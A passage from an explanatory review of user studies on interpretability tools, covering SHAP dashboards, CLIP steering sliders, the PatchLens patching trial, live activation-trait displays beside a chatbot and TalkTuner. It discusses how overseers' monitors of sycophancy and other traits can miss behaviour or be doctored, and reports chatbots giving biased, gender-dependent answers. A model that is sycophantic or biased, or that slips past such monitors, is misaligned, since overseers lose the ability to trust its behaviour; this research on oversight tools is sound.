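| Interactive, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard | 41 | 3.3 |
| Interactive, Google's What-If Tool | 42 | 4.6 |

The people with tools did hardly any better than random guessing, which would have scored 40 per cent because the researchers counted two of each question's five options as correct.

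Kaur, Conrad and colleagues attribute the result to satisficing, or settling for an answer that seems good enough. People see a plausible answer in a finished plot and stop looking. The researchers had hoped that interactive controls would make people think harder, but the controls mostly made the task more tiring. Liu and colleagues likewise found that interactive controls did not improve people's predictions about defendants.

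The group without ready-made explanations could still follow a link to explanation software and open hints, one of which contained an explanation plot. Its members also spent at least four times as long on the questions. The experiment therefore shows that people did better when they had to work for an explanation, but not whether tool users would have done as well if they had spent the same amount of time.

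In this experiment, people who answered more accurately tended to be less confident in their answers (a correlation of −0.25). This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2020 survey, which asked how confident people were that they understood the plots. The correlation also combines all five groups, and the group without ready-made explanations was both the most accurate and more cautious. That could produce a negative correlation even if more confident people were more accurate within each group.

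Experience gave little protection here. People who had worked with machine learning for longer were just as likely to settle for a plausible answer. Those who had spent more hours using interpretability tools were less likely to choose the wrong answer suggested by a quick look at the plot, but this experience explained only about 9 per cent of the variation on this measure.

### Correcting an image model with a slider

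The tools in these studies explained a model's predictions but didn't let users change its activations, which is called steering. *From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight machine learning researchers and engineers who could both see explanations and steer as they worked with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Seven of them had never used steering before.

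The tool splits CLIP's internal representation of an image into components, such as one that responds to women and another that responds to written text. It ranks the components by how much they appear to contribute to a prediction. The user can then move a slider to set a component's activation anywhere from zero to double its original value.

Participants had to correct two kinds of mistake. In one task, words written across a picture made the model misclassify it. In the other, replacing a man with a woman in a picture made the model predict a lower-status job. Participants could see the correct label for each picture. They first studied the components without the slider and then used it.

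All eight participants corrected both mistakes. Seven did so by suppressing components they suspected, and two boosted components for the answer they wanted. One participant, who did both, saw the probability of "zebra" fall from 72 to 11 per cent and that of "banana" rise to 80 per cent.

In 3 of the 16 cases, however, the participant corrected the prediction without identifying the component responsible. One of these participants needed four attempts and never worked out that the text was the problem. Only one of the eight participants understood how the slider changed the activations, and four thought it adjusted the model's weights. People can therefore get the output they want without understanding the model or the control they are using.

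The slider changed the reasons participants gave for their trust. Before they had it, two expressed strong trust because the explanations seemed plausible. Afterwards, six cited how the model had responded to their changes. One said that removing the text component and getting the right answer "is a proof for the hypothesis".

The model's response is better evidence than a plausible story, because it could have shown the hypothesis to be wrong. But it shows only that the component mattered for that picture. Five participants acknowledged limits to their conclusions without being asked, and seven named at least one risk when the interviewer asked about concerns:

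- Changing one component might affect others (three participants).
- A correction to one picture might not work on others (three participants).
- Too much steering might make the model worse overall (two participants).

One participant wanted results from a full test set, and another would not rely on the method in medicine without further checks. A third suggested that the tool show a score for how a correction affects the whole model.

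Labarta and colleagues recorded who found each fault and who corrected it, as well as participants' opinions. But everyone succeeded at the corrections, and both faults were easy to see in the pictures, so the tasks could not distinguish people who understood the model well from people who did not. The researchers also did not ask participants to predict what effect their corrections would have on new pictures. They interpret the participants' reservations as evidence of calibrated reasoning, but a person can list a method's risks and still be overconfident about the next case.

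Labarta and colleagues found only two earlier studies that measured how steering affects people. In one, 190 people rated the emotions they perceived in steered text. In the other, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested *ConceptViz*, an interface for finding and steering features in a language model, with 12 computer science students, three of whom had worked on explainability. The students looked for the feature most relevant to "negative emotions", explored a topic of their own, and then rated ten statements about the tool's usefulness and usability.

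Average ratings were between 4.33 and 4.67 out of 5. The students agreed, for example, that the steering view let them observe how a feature affects the model's output (4.58). But Li and colleagues do not report how many students found a suitable feature, so the ratings show only that the students liked the tool.

One of the paper's demonstrations shows how such a tool can correct a mistake. A user found that a feature labelled as referring to plants also responded to "plant" meaning a factory. The user then tested the feature by using it to steer a sentence about a beautiful garden, and the text mentioned more plants. A sentence about a factory would have been a harder test of what the feature does.

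*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, recommends asking people who have been given an explanation to predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, and comparing their predictions with those of people who have no explanation. Neither evaluation of these steering tools did this. The review also warns that expertise can distort such comparisons, because an explanation clear to an interpretability researcher may mean little to a doctor, and vice versa.

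### How expertise helps and how it misleads

Experts know more of the ways a method can fail. For example, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that unstable findings about a model's internals "can lead to unjustified confidence" in its safety, and calls for statistical checks. Experts can also run controls that a beginner might not think of. When a refusal direction seems to work, they can try a random direction of the same size, as Suresh and colleagues did.

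Experts may also be less inclined to regard knowledge as certain. *Experts' and Novices' Perception of Ignorance and Knowledge in Different Research Disciplines* compared experts and novices in history, medicine, physics and psychology. Novices' belief that knowledge is certain had an average score of 2.9, compared with 2.5 for experts. The difference was small, and experts' scores were not significantly related to how they rated their own knowledge. An expert who accepts that knowledge in their field is uncertain can still overrate their own understanding of it.

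Experts could plausibly become overconfident in a method because they have reputations to protect, may have spent years on it, and remember the times it worked. None of the studies of practitioners measured the effects of these factors, but one survey participant reported being willing to deploy the census model based on past experience with similar performance figures.

Graduates tend to overestimate how well they can explain topics from their own field. In *The Curse of Expertise*, Fisher and Keil (2016) traced this to details that people had forgotten without realising it. This may apply less to someone who uses a method every day than to a manager who learned it years ago and now approves other people's results.

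The most direct comparison of experts and novices using an interpretability tool is *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists used SHAP to explore a model that predicted who survived the Titanic, then answered ten questions about the model's outputs. Novices got 80.9 per cent right and experts 74.2 per cent, but their confidence was almost the same, at 5.95 and 6.1 out of 7.

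With groups this small, the difference in scores could easily be chance. The researchers classified people using a test of AI knowledge and an interview, and all 23 participants were between 21 and 30 years old, so even the experts were not veterans. Still, the study found no sign that greater expertise brought better answers or more suitable confidence.

The two groups seemed to make different mistakes. Novices studied the plots closely and returned to them before answering, but often accepted them as the truth. Experts questioned how SHAP calculates its values, compared its results with what they already knew, and wrote their own code to check them. But they skimmed the plots, and many stopped consulting them once they felt they understood enough. Several blamed SHAP for problems that came from the data or the model, and only two told these apart.

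An expert's scepticism can be misplaced too. If a plot shows something strange, an overseer who distrusts the tool may dismiss a real fault in the model, while a novice who trusts it may invent a reason why the result makes sense. Naqvi and colleagues suggest having experts and novices write down their interpretations separately before comparing them, so that the experts' doubts don't sway the novices. They did not test this, since participants in their study worked alone. Other researchers have had expert teams audit models with planted flaws, which is closer to how overseers work.

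## Novices patching activations in a 70-billion-parameter model

Lincroft and colleagues tested what 61 people with no formal background in AI knew about language models after changing a model's activations by hand. None of the studies of practitioners included such a test. Participants used a tool called PatchLens to read and patch activations in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which has 70 billion parameters, or weights, and is far larger than GPT-2, the model that Transformer Explainer runs.

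### Reading a layer as words

PatchLens turns activations into words with the logit lens. A language model gets its final score for each token by multiplying its last activation by a large table of numbers, the unembedding matrix. The logit lens does the same with an activation from an earlier layer:

scores at a layer = unembedding matrix × activation at that layer

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, a post about GPT-2. In the version of GPT-2 the post examines, each activation is a list of 1,600 numbers, and the multiplication produces 50,257 scores, one per token. Activations from the middle of a model aren't guaranteed to give sensible words. The post suggests that they do because each layer adds to the activation it receives instead of replacing it, so the numbers keep roughly the same meaning from layer to layer.

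The lens's guesses tend to improve through the layers. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the guess was "oreceptor" in earlier layers and the correct "oregressive" in later ones. But the model's final answer can rank low in the lens until the very last layers, as it did when GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma" in a text that used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the logit lens unreliable on some other models, including BLOOM and GPT Neo, and proposed a version that learns a correction for each layer. Researchers have to fit this version to each model separately, and it adds a step that the model itself does not perform. Lincroft and colleagues kept the original, which makes the words in PatchLens a rougher guide to what an activation contains.

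### Dragging one cell onto another

PatchLens arranges these words in a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each layer. Clicking a cell lists its ten top-ranked words. When the user drags a cell from one sentence's grid onto another's, a third grid shows the new run. Colours mark the inserted activation, the cells that changed and the cells the patch did not reach.

The result is easy to overinterpret. By layer 20, the activation at "Tower" already reflects what the earlier layers computed. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching a single activation can therefore restore an answer even when the model also needs earlier components to produce it.

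The model predicts the next token directly from the final layer's activation at the last token. Copying that activation from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower's location into one about the Colosseum's therefore has to produce "Paris", however the model handles landmarks. A beginner could easily mistake this result for a discovery about where the model stores the landmark's location.

### A trial against another interactive tool

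Lincroft and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They randomly assigned participants to use either PatchLens or *Transformer Explainer*, which had taught beginners well in its own evaluation. After some exclusions, 32 PatchLens users and 29 *Transformer Explainer* users remained. Of these 61 people, 52 used generative AI at least several times a week. PatchLens users followed a tutorial with nine units and 18 ready-made prompts. The median session lasted 54 minutes, including the surveys.

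Participants then rated how much mental effort the session took and answered 13 multiple-choice questions on nine topics that either tool could teach. One question described a model that writes "I am 99% sure that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin" and asked what the "99%" means. The correct answer was that the model generates the number the same way as the rest of the sentence. With four options per question, guessing would give an average of 3.25 correct answers.

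Finally, participants rated how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that they could explain each topic.

| Measure | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer | Difference (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (of 13) | 7.44 | 8.66 | −1.22 (−2.78 to 0.34) |
| Average self-rating (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.30 | +0.16 (−0.33 to 0.65) |
| Rescaled self-rating minus accuracy (percentage points) | +4.8 | −10.5 | no interval reported |
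| Median mental demand (0 to 10) | 7 | 8 | see below |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 | no interval reported |

The trial provides some evidence that patching felt easier, taught people no more than the other tool, and left them just as sure of themselves. If all three claims were true, PatchLens would be a good example of a tool that produces unwarranted confidence, but the evidence is not strong enough to establish them.

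### Did people learn less?

The interval for the difference in test scores runs from almost three questions in favor of Transformer Explainer to a third of a question in favor of PatchLens. People are therefore unlikely to have learned much more of what this test measured from PatchLens than from Transformer Explainer, but they may have learned about as much or a good deal less.

One question accounts for a quarter of the difference. Three of its four answer options, including the correct one, mentioned the model's weights, a term that appears in Transformer Explainer but not in the PatchLens tutorial. A PatchLens user could have understood the idea without recognising it in the answers. Without this question, the difference is 0.91 out of 12.

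The groups also differed before they started. Transformer Explainer users were about two-thirds of a standard deviation more interested in learning about AI, while PatchLens users had seen more about AI in the media and used it somewhat more often. Adjusting for the two covariates the researchers treated as imbalanced made little difference to the estimate (−1.28). Adding back the six people they excluded, four of whom had changed their stated AI background until they qualified, shrank it to −0.54.

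The test was at least hard enough to distinguish between participants. By contrast, *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) reports an evaluation of another interface to model internals in which 18 computer science students answered nearly everything correctly. Even the novices averaged 95 per cent, so there was little room for anyone to be overconfident.

### Were PatchLens users overconfident?

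The figures of +4.8 and −10.5 seem to show that PatchLens users overrated themselves and Transformer Explainer users underrated themselves. To compare ratings with test scores, Lincroft and colleagues converted each rating *x* to a percentage:

rescaled rating = (*x* − 1) / 4 × 100%

Lincroft and colleagues convert a rating of 1 to 0 per cent, 3 to 50 per cent and 5 to 100 per cent. They use these percentages only for display, and do not claim that people who choose 3 expect to get half the questions right.

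A rating of 1 could just as reasonably be converted to 25 per cent, since someone who understands nothing would still guess about a quarter of the answers right. On that scale, the average ratings become about 71 per cent for PatchLens and 68 per cent for Transformer Explainer, compared with test scores of 57 and 67 per cent. Both groups then overrate themselves, though Transformer Explainer users do so only slightly.

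The contrast between the groups depends less on the conversion. It is 12 or 13 points on either scale when calculated from the overall averages. About 9 of those points come from the difference in test scores and the rest from the difference in ratings. Chance could explain both differences, so it could also explain much of the contrast.

Self-ratings were higher than accuracy on six of the nine topics with PatchLens but on only one with Transformer Explainer. This is weak evidence of which topics people misjudged, because their ratings barely varied between topics, so the gap was largest where they did worst on the test.

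### Could people tell which topics they understood?

Lincroft and colleagues tested whether people were more likely to answer correctly on topics they had rated above their own average. They call this within-person calibration, and it is close to resolution.

Among PatchLens users, rating a topic one point higher was associated with an increase of 0.25 in the log-odds of a correct answer (95% CI −0.12 to 0.62). This would raise a 57 per cent chance of answering correctly to about 63 per cent (54 to 71). Among Transformer Explainer users, the change was −0.09 (−0.46 to 0.28), which would lower a 67 per cent chance to about 65 per cent (56 to 73).

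PatchLens users may therefore have had a fairly good idea of which topics they understood, or none at all. Fifteen of the 61 participants gave every topic the same rating, so their answers could not contribute to the estimate. Six topics had only one question each, and a person who knew nothing about the topic had a one-in-four chance of answering correctly.

The estimates lean towards better resolution with PatchLens, contrary to the tempting account, but the interval for the difference between the groups also includes zero.

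The result was clearer when comparing people with one another. Those who rated themselves higher overall also tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.44 for PatchLens and 0.52 for Transformer Explainer. The ratings were therefore some guide to how much a person knew, even if they did not reliably show which topics the person knew.

### Less effort, but for what reason?

The difference in mental demand is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.009). Ten PatchLens users rated the demand below 7, compared with two Transformer Explainer users. If we draw one person at random from each group, the PatchLens user is 38 percentage points more likely to have reported the lower demand than the higher (95% CI 12 to 61).

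People could mistake low effort for learning, as they do the ease of a fluent lecture. David, Biwer and colleagues (2024), in *The Relation Between Perceived Mental Effort, Monitoring Judgments, and Learning Outcomes*, combined earlier studies and found that people who reported more effort tended to think they had learned less. Effort was related to actual learning only indirectly, through these judgements.

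When effort was one standard deviation lower, people judged their learning to be only about a fifth of a standard deviation higher. PatchLens users' slightly higher self-ratings fit this pattern, but an effect that small would be hard to detect among 61 people.

It is also unclear what the effort ratings measured. *Dissociations between data-driven and goal-driven effort reports* used separate questions for how much effort a lecture required and how much people chose to put in. The PatchLens trial used a single question about mental demand, so lower ratings could mean that users found the session easier or that they tried less hard.

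Something other than patching may have made the session easier. The tutorial also covered other subjects, such as putting worked examples in a prompt, and Lincroft and colleagues do not report how many people completed a patch. One participant wrote of the drag-and-drop step, "I don't think I got it to work".

Participants' written comments suggest another explanation. Thirteen Transformer Explainer users mentioned unfamiliar terms or missing background knowledge, compared with three PatchLens users, and ten said they were confused, compared with two. PatchLens users more often had trouble with the controls. Since the PatchLens tutorial avoids most technical vocabulary, simpler wording could have reduced the effort even if patching did not.

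### How sure were people before the test?

Just after answering questions on each topic, participants rated how well they could explain it. A hard question can make people doubt themselves, so these ratings may not reflect how confident they were when they stopped using the tool.

Participants completed two other measures before the test. In the first, they rated their agreement that they could explain why a model gave one response and not another. Agreement rose for more PatchLens users than Transformer Explainer users, but the odds ratio of 1.56 had an interval of 0.57 to 4.30, which includes 1, or no difference. The second measured their confidence in their general abilities with AI, which rose from 3.92 to 4.09 with PatchLens and fell from 3.94 to 3.84 with Transformer Explainer. The adjusted difference was 0.27, but its interval included zero (−0.05 to 0.59).

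These measures weakly suggest that PatchLens raised confidence more than the other tool did. The statement about a particular response is the closest the trial came to measuring an overseer's belief about a model. However, participants did not have to explain or predict a particular response in the test, so we can't tell whether the added confidence was justified.

A comparison of two interactive tools could also hide an effect that they share. If controlling a model makes people overconfident, Transformer Explainer could have made its users overconfident too, because they can type their own text and change the model's settings. Adding a group that saw the same patches as fixed pictures would show how much difference the dragging makes.

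The test's 13 questions were also about language models in general, so someone could answer them all correctly and still have no idea what Llama would predict after a new patch or which requests a steered model would refuse.

### New words in familiar sentences

PatchLens users wrote 78 prompts from scratch, while Transformer Explainer users wrote one. The tools encourage different behaviour, since Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence loaded and PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt. Even so, more than half of the PatchLens users wrote prompts beyond the 18 they had.

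Many of their prompts followed the tutorial closely. To show that the model has access only to what is in the prompt, the tutorial had it complete "Earlier I told you my favorite color. My favorite color is". One participant replaced the colour with a kind of pet. Twelve people wrote factual sentences like the ones about landmarks, such as "the capital of australia is", and 14 made up their own patterns of arithmetic examples.

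Lincroft and colleagues see this as a strength, because the tutorial gave people a form of question they could reuse. That seems right for learning how a technique works, but people also have to change the form of the question to find a model boundary. The overseer who wrote ten fraud requests changed the details too, but all ten fell on the same side of the boundary.

A few prompts were more adventurous. After seeing false arithmetic in the tutorial, one participant tried the same with language, asking the model to continue a text that began "Cats are made up of small mice". A prompt like this could show where a pattern stops holding, but only if the person predicts the answer before running it.

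### Philosophers who would not generalise

The workshop that Lincroft and colleagues held before building PatchLens is evidence against the idea that looking inside a model makes people draw sweeping conclusions. After a tutorial on the logit lens, its thirteen philosophy students explored their own questions with Llama-3.1-8B. Nine of the ten who completed this part found signs of potentially interesting behaviour.

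One student, looking for gender stereotypes, gave the model the pairs "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress" and left "pilot:" for it to complete. Several middle-layer readings ranked "steward" highly before the model answered "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student wrote of being "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions about general trends", though it would have been easy to conclude that the model had a stereotype and then suppressed it.

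This caution was well founded. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that methods such as the logit lens mostly show what information can be decoded from an activation, not whether the model uses it. Another student called the lens "only a partial view", and several asked for a way to test whether the model used what they saw, which is why PatchLens includes patching.

The students may have been unusually careful. Philosophers have practice questioning how far a conclusion follows, and facilitators were there to help. Some students said their trust in the method came from talking to the facilitators, not from the results. Patching could also have weakened their caution, since it gives people the test they felt was missing.

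In a later trial of the first version of PatchLens with ten other philosophy students, two lost confidence in the tool when an extra space at the end of a prompt produced misleading results. Lincroft and colleagues rightly fixed the fault, but users of the finished tool have one less reason to doubt what they see.

### What a single patch leaves out

PatchLens patches one activation, at one layer and position, in one pair of sentences, and it uses the original logit lens. Lincroft and colleagues write that neither limit is visible in the output. The screen shows "Paris" whether or not the finding would hold for other pairs of landmarks.

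Results can vary a lot from one pair of inputs to the next. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* measured how much individual connections inside GPT-2 small affected its answers. Across pairs of inputs from the same task, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its average. The paper studied single connections, while PatchLens moves whole activations, but the findings show why one result may not predict the next.

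Wording can matter as well. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) looked for the circuits, or sets of connections, that GPT-2 small uses to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. The circuits fell into two groups depending on how the sentence was built, and the groups shared almost no connections. A person who patched only one kind of sentence could therefore find one mechanism and miss the other.

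*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* reported a more encouraging result with reworded prompts. On average, about 80 per cent of the connections in any two circuits appeared in both. But each of those circuits came from a whole set of prompts, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single sentences. Someone dragging one cell in PatchLens is closer to the single-sentence case.

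*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises treating a patch as a local result and checking it with new kinds of prompts and with patches from unrelated activations. A PatchLens user could do some of this by trying other landmarks and wordings, or by dragging in an activation from an unrelated sentence. The tool shows "Paris" without requiring any of these checks.

Lincroft and colleagues conclude that a tool should explain, right beside the result, what a patch cannot establish, and they say PatchLens only partly does this. They also compare its users' high self-ratings with the overconfidence that Kaur and colleagues found among practitioners. That comparison goes further than the trial supports, because none of the 13 questions covered what a patch shows, so users may or may not have understood its limits.

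## A live display of activations beside a chatbot

Lincroft and colleagues tested PatchLens users' general knowledge of language models. Karny and colleagues instead asked people to judge how one particular model behaves, with or without a display of its activations beside the chat. Their trial is the main evidence that showing people a model's internals can restrain their confidence.

### From an activation to an empathy score

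The display covered six pairs of opposite traits, such as empathetic and unempathetic, toxic and respectful, and sycophantic and honest. To find a direction for empathy, the researchers used pairs of system prompts, the instructions given to a chatbot before a conversation. One prompt in each pair called for compassion and the other for detachment. Under each prompt, the model in the trial, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, responded to 40 situations, such as a friend losing a job.

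This produced 400 replies per trait. A second language model graded how strongly each reply showed the trait, and the researchers discarded replies that did not fit their prompt. They computed the direction, *b*, as one would a steering direction, by subtracting the average activation for the cold replies from the average for the empathetic ones.

During a chat, the tool takes the activation *a* at the last token before the model's reply and measures how far it extends along that direction:

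score = (*a* · *b*) / ‖*b*‖

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results. The bottom is the length of *b*.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the empathetic replies average (3, −1) and the cold ones average (0, −5). Subtracting the second from the first gives the direction (3, 4), which has length 5. If the activation before the next reply is (1, −2), the score is (1 × 3 − 2 × 4) / 5 = −1.

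The tool then divides the score by the most extreme one the researchers found in simulations. If the lowest was −5, a score of −1 becomes 0.2, and the user sees "unempathetic" at 20 per cent.

### Two conversations and three side panels

Each of the 246 participants had two ten-minute conversations with the chatbot, each with a different system prompt. One prompt described a formal, compliant assistant, and the other described a bold role-player with a mind of its own. Participants read the prompt and rated the six traits from −10 to +10, then chatted and rated them again.

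Nobody saw any scores in the first session. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned 81 people to a plain list of the traits, 85 to a static chart calculated from the system prompt alone, and 80 to a live chart that updated after every turn. The live version also plotted each trait's past scores and flagged the trait that had just changed most.

To compare ratings with scores, Karny and colleagues divided the ratings by 10 and calculated what they call calibration error:

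error = √(average over the six traits of (rating − score)²)

This measure is the typical gap between a person's ratings and the tool's scores. Despite its name, it does not measure calibration in the usual sense, because the researchers did not ask how sure people were of each rating.

In the first session, the typical gap was between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale from −1 to 1. People picked the correct side of each pair, such as toxic or respectful, only about 52 per cent of the time. Talking to the chatbot seemed to make their guesses worse. Measured against the starting scores, the average error rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-player.

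The table shows the effects of the displays in the second session, as Cohen's d. Negative numbers mean smaller errors.

| When people gave the rating | Score it was compared with | Any display against none | Live against static |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before chatting | From the system prompt | −0.49 | not significant |
| After chatting | From the system prompt | −0.34 | not significant |
| After chatting | After the last turn | −0.35 | not significant |
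| After chatting | Average over all turns | −0.36 | −0.32 |

An effect of −0.36 means that the average person with a display had a smaller error than about 64 per cent of people without one. On the same measure, the displays helped mainly with the role-player, whose behaviour was harder to judge.

The live chart beat the static one on only one of four comparisons (p = 0.037). Karny and colleagues argue that this comparison fits the task best because people had to rate the whole conversation. That is reasonable, but they did not preregister the trial, which would have recorded their choice of main comparison before they saw the data. They recommend preregistration for future replications.

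### The answers were on the screen

The main problem is that the researchers scored people against the same numbers that the display showed. This is clearest for the ratings people gave before chatting. The chart sat beside the rating form, and its scores were the correct answers, so anyone who copied them would have had almost no error. This comparison produced the largest effect, but the effect would have been far larger if everyone had copied the chart.

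After the chat, people filled in a form rating the "activation level" of each trait. People without a display had never seen an activation level, so they may have rated how kind or honest the replies seemed.

Karny and colleagues reply that people had to combine what they saw across the conversation, because the chart shows one turn at a time and the correct answer was an average over all of them. The results give this some support. If people with the live chart had just copied its last state, they should have clearly beaten the static group on the score after the last turn, and they did not.

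However, the live display also plotted each trait's past scores, and people can estimate an average from a line on a graph with little insight into the chatbot. They can also combine the readings well when the readings themselves are inaccurate. Karny and colleagues warn that a company could lower the sycophancy scores shown on such a display to make its product look safer. If researchers then scored people against the doctored numbers, those who believed the display would appear the best informed.

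The displays also did not significantly change how often people picked the correct side of each pair (p = 0.67). People may have reduced their errors just by giving milder ratings. Suppose the chatbot scores either 0.2 or −0.2 on every trait, and someone picks the correct side for three of the six. If all her ratings are 0.7 or −0.7, her error is 0.73. If she keeps the same sides but changes the ratings to 0.4 and −0.4, her error falls to 0.45. She is still no better at telling a toxic chatbot from a respectful one, which an overseer would need to do.

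### Kind replies and a negative score

One participant, P224, read the chatbot's replies as kind while its empathy score stayed negative. The trial counted any rating of that chatbot as empathetic as wrong. But a chatbot's behaviour, in the ordinary sense, is what it writes, and by that standard P224's reading was more accurate than the score.

Because the score measures the model's internals, it would be most valuable when replies mislead. A flattering answer, for example, may seem honest to the person it flatters. But in such cases the score needs support from other evidence, such as the model contradicting itself when another user holds the opposite opinion. It is hard to think of similar evidence that could show that consistently kind replies were really unempathetic.

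A score can also be negative because zero on this scale is not necessarily halfway between empathetic and cold. In the example with two numbers, the average empathetic reply scores 1 and the average cold one scores −4. The activation that scored −1 is closer to the empathetic average, even though the display labels it unempathetic. This may not be what happened to P224, but the formula allows it, and it could help explain why people in the first session picked the correct side barely more often than chance.

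The score might also partly track the subject of the conversation. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) looked for directions that predict which tasks a model prefers. Several worked well on familiar kinds of task, but only one still worked on topics the researchers had left out when building the directions. The others had picked up features of particular topics. An empathy direction built from conversations about personal troubles could have the same weakness.

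Karny and colleagues checked that user messages could move the scores. In simulated chats, messages written to bring out empathy raised the empathy score by an average of 0.66, but messages written to bring out sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. Either the messages failed to make the chatbot sycophantic or the score failed to detect it, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Someone monitoring the chatbot for sycophancy might find a steady score reassuring in either case.

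These doubts also apply to the finding that ten minutes of chatting made people worse judges. If the scores missed something real about the replies, people who noticed it would have learned more about the chatbot, but their judgments would have moved further from the scores.

### Did the display restrain confidence?

Participants rated their ability to predict the model's behaviour on a seven-point scale before the first session and after the second. Among people who never saw a display, the average rating rose by 0.41 points (p = 0.046) and trust in the model rose by 0.27 (p = 0.014). Neither rose significantly among people who saw a display. Karny and colleagues take this as a sign that the displays made people aware of the limits of their predictions, while people who saw none grew more confident but no more accurate.

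Their conclusion relies on separate tests within each group. *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used* criticises this approach, using the example of an anti-ageing cream trial in which researchers compared wrinkles in each group with that group's own starting point. A significant change in only one group would not show that the cream works better than the placebo, because the two changes could be almost the same size. Researchers have to compare the changes with each other to find out.

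*It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) shows how misleading such comparisons can be. If two identical experiments give p-values of 0.2 and 0.005, their estimates differ by only about 1.1 times the standard error of the difference, which could easily be chance. Yet most people would dismiss the first result and call the second strong evidence.

The same reasoning applies to the chatbot trial. The rise in the group without a display had a p-value of 0.046, so its confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.8 points. If ratings varied as much in the other groups, the average rating in a group of 80 people could have risen by 0.40, almost the same amount, and narrowly missed significance. Even if the average rating in the two display groups had not changed, comparing them with the group without a display would have given a p-value of about 0.10. The displays may well have restrained confidence,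 but these figures are weak evidence that they did.

It is also unclear whether the extra confidence was unwarranted. People without a display spent 20 minutes talking to the model under two prompts, and they may have become better at predicting what it would write. Their ratings of its activations can't rule this out.

### An earlier display that raised trust

In an earlier trial by the same researchers, people who saw a chart of a chatbot's predicted traits trusted the chatbot more. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) had 80 people write a system prompt for a chatbot that gives emotional support, and showed 42 of them a static chart of the chatbot's predicted traits before they chatted with it. Afterwards, those 42 rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 in the group without a chart (d = 0.46, p = 0.042). They rated the chart's helpfulness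 at 5.98 out of 7.

Yet they were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour, revised their prompts no more often, and ended up with similar chatbots. The researchers conclude that the chart increased trust without causing overconfidence. But people who trust a chatbot more without being better able to predict or improve it may trust it too much.

The rise in trust may also be due to chance. It was the only significant result among ten comparisons of questionnaire answers, and the groups did not differ significantly in how much their trust changed from before to after the chat (p = 0.437).

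In this trial, shorter system prompts also gave more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning, and the scores were reliable only when the prompts used complete, properly punctuated sentences. Someone who shortened a prompt could therefore see a trait grow stronger on the chart and wrongly conclude that the chatbot would behave differently.

The chart could still give a useful warning. One participant had asked for truth and honesty, noticed that the chart did not show them as priorities, and then received false information from the chatbot. People who see only a chatbot's replies may not learn that it is unreliable until they catch a mistake.

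### Changing the chatbot's picture of its user

Participants in both trials could read activations but not change them. The 2026 trial also used a single model with 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the one in PatchLens.

An older interface, TalkTuner, did let people make changes. Chen, Wu and colleagues built it for a 13-billion-parameter chatbot and described it in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). It estimates the user's age, gender, education and social class from the chatbot's activations and shows the estimates beside the chat. Users can correct an estimate, and the tool then steers the model and generates a new reply.

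The researchers tried the display with 19 people, most of them students or researchers. Unlike the trait scores, most of these estimates could be checked against participants' own reports of their age, gender and education. After six turns, the estimates were right 78 per cent of the time. Averaged over all turns, they were more accurate for men (70.4 per cent) than for women (58.6 per cent).

Participants' trust depended on what they found. Ten linked their trust to how accurately the display described them. Many used the controls to see how the chatbot would treat someone else, and nearly half of all participants found biased responses. One asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, set his social class to low, and got an eight-day one. A woman got better answers after setting her gender to male, which made her trust the chatbot less. In this study, changing the internals gave people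 reasons for doubt that they would probably not have found by chatting.

However, users cannot fully judge how well a display describes the model by checking it against their own details. TalkTuner classed one man as female, and the chatbot suggested dresses. The display got his gender wrong but correctly showed how the chatbot was treating him. Someone in his position might stop trusting the display just when it explains the chatbot's behaviour.

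The best directions for reading a trait were also not the best for changing it. Chen and colleagues steered the chatbot's answers to 30 questions towards a male or a female user. The answers changed as intended for 80 per cent of the questions with directions trained to read gender, and for 93 per cent with directions trained separately for control. A person who sees an accurate reading therefore can't assume that pushing the model along the same direction will work equally well.

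One participant said, "I liked toggling and seeing how the responses change". Chen and colleagues did not ask people to predict those changes before seeing them, so the study does not show whether toggling made anyone better at predicting the chatbot's replies.

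## Feature steering that works on chosen examples

TalkTuner's users learned something about the chatbot by changing its internals, but each result covered only the request on the screen. A control can work well on chosen examples and fail on others, so an overseer who generalises from such a demonstration can become too sure of a model even if she is modest about her own understanding. Much of the evidence on this comes from sparse autoencoders, which supply labelled features such as "fraud" and "refusal".

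### From activations to labelled features

The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret, because one number often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers think that models represent more concepts than an activation has numbers, by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to recover these directions. It learns a large dictionary of them and approximates each activation by adding up a few:

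activation ≈ constant + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Each *d* is the direction of one feature, and each *z* is how strongly that feature is active. Training favours a close match that uses few features, so almost every *z* is zero for any given token.

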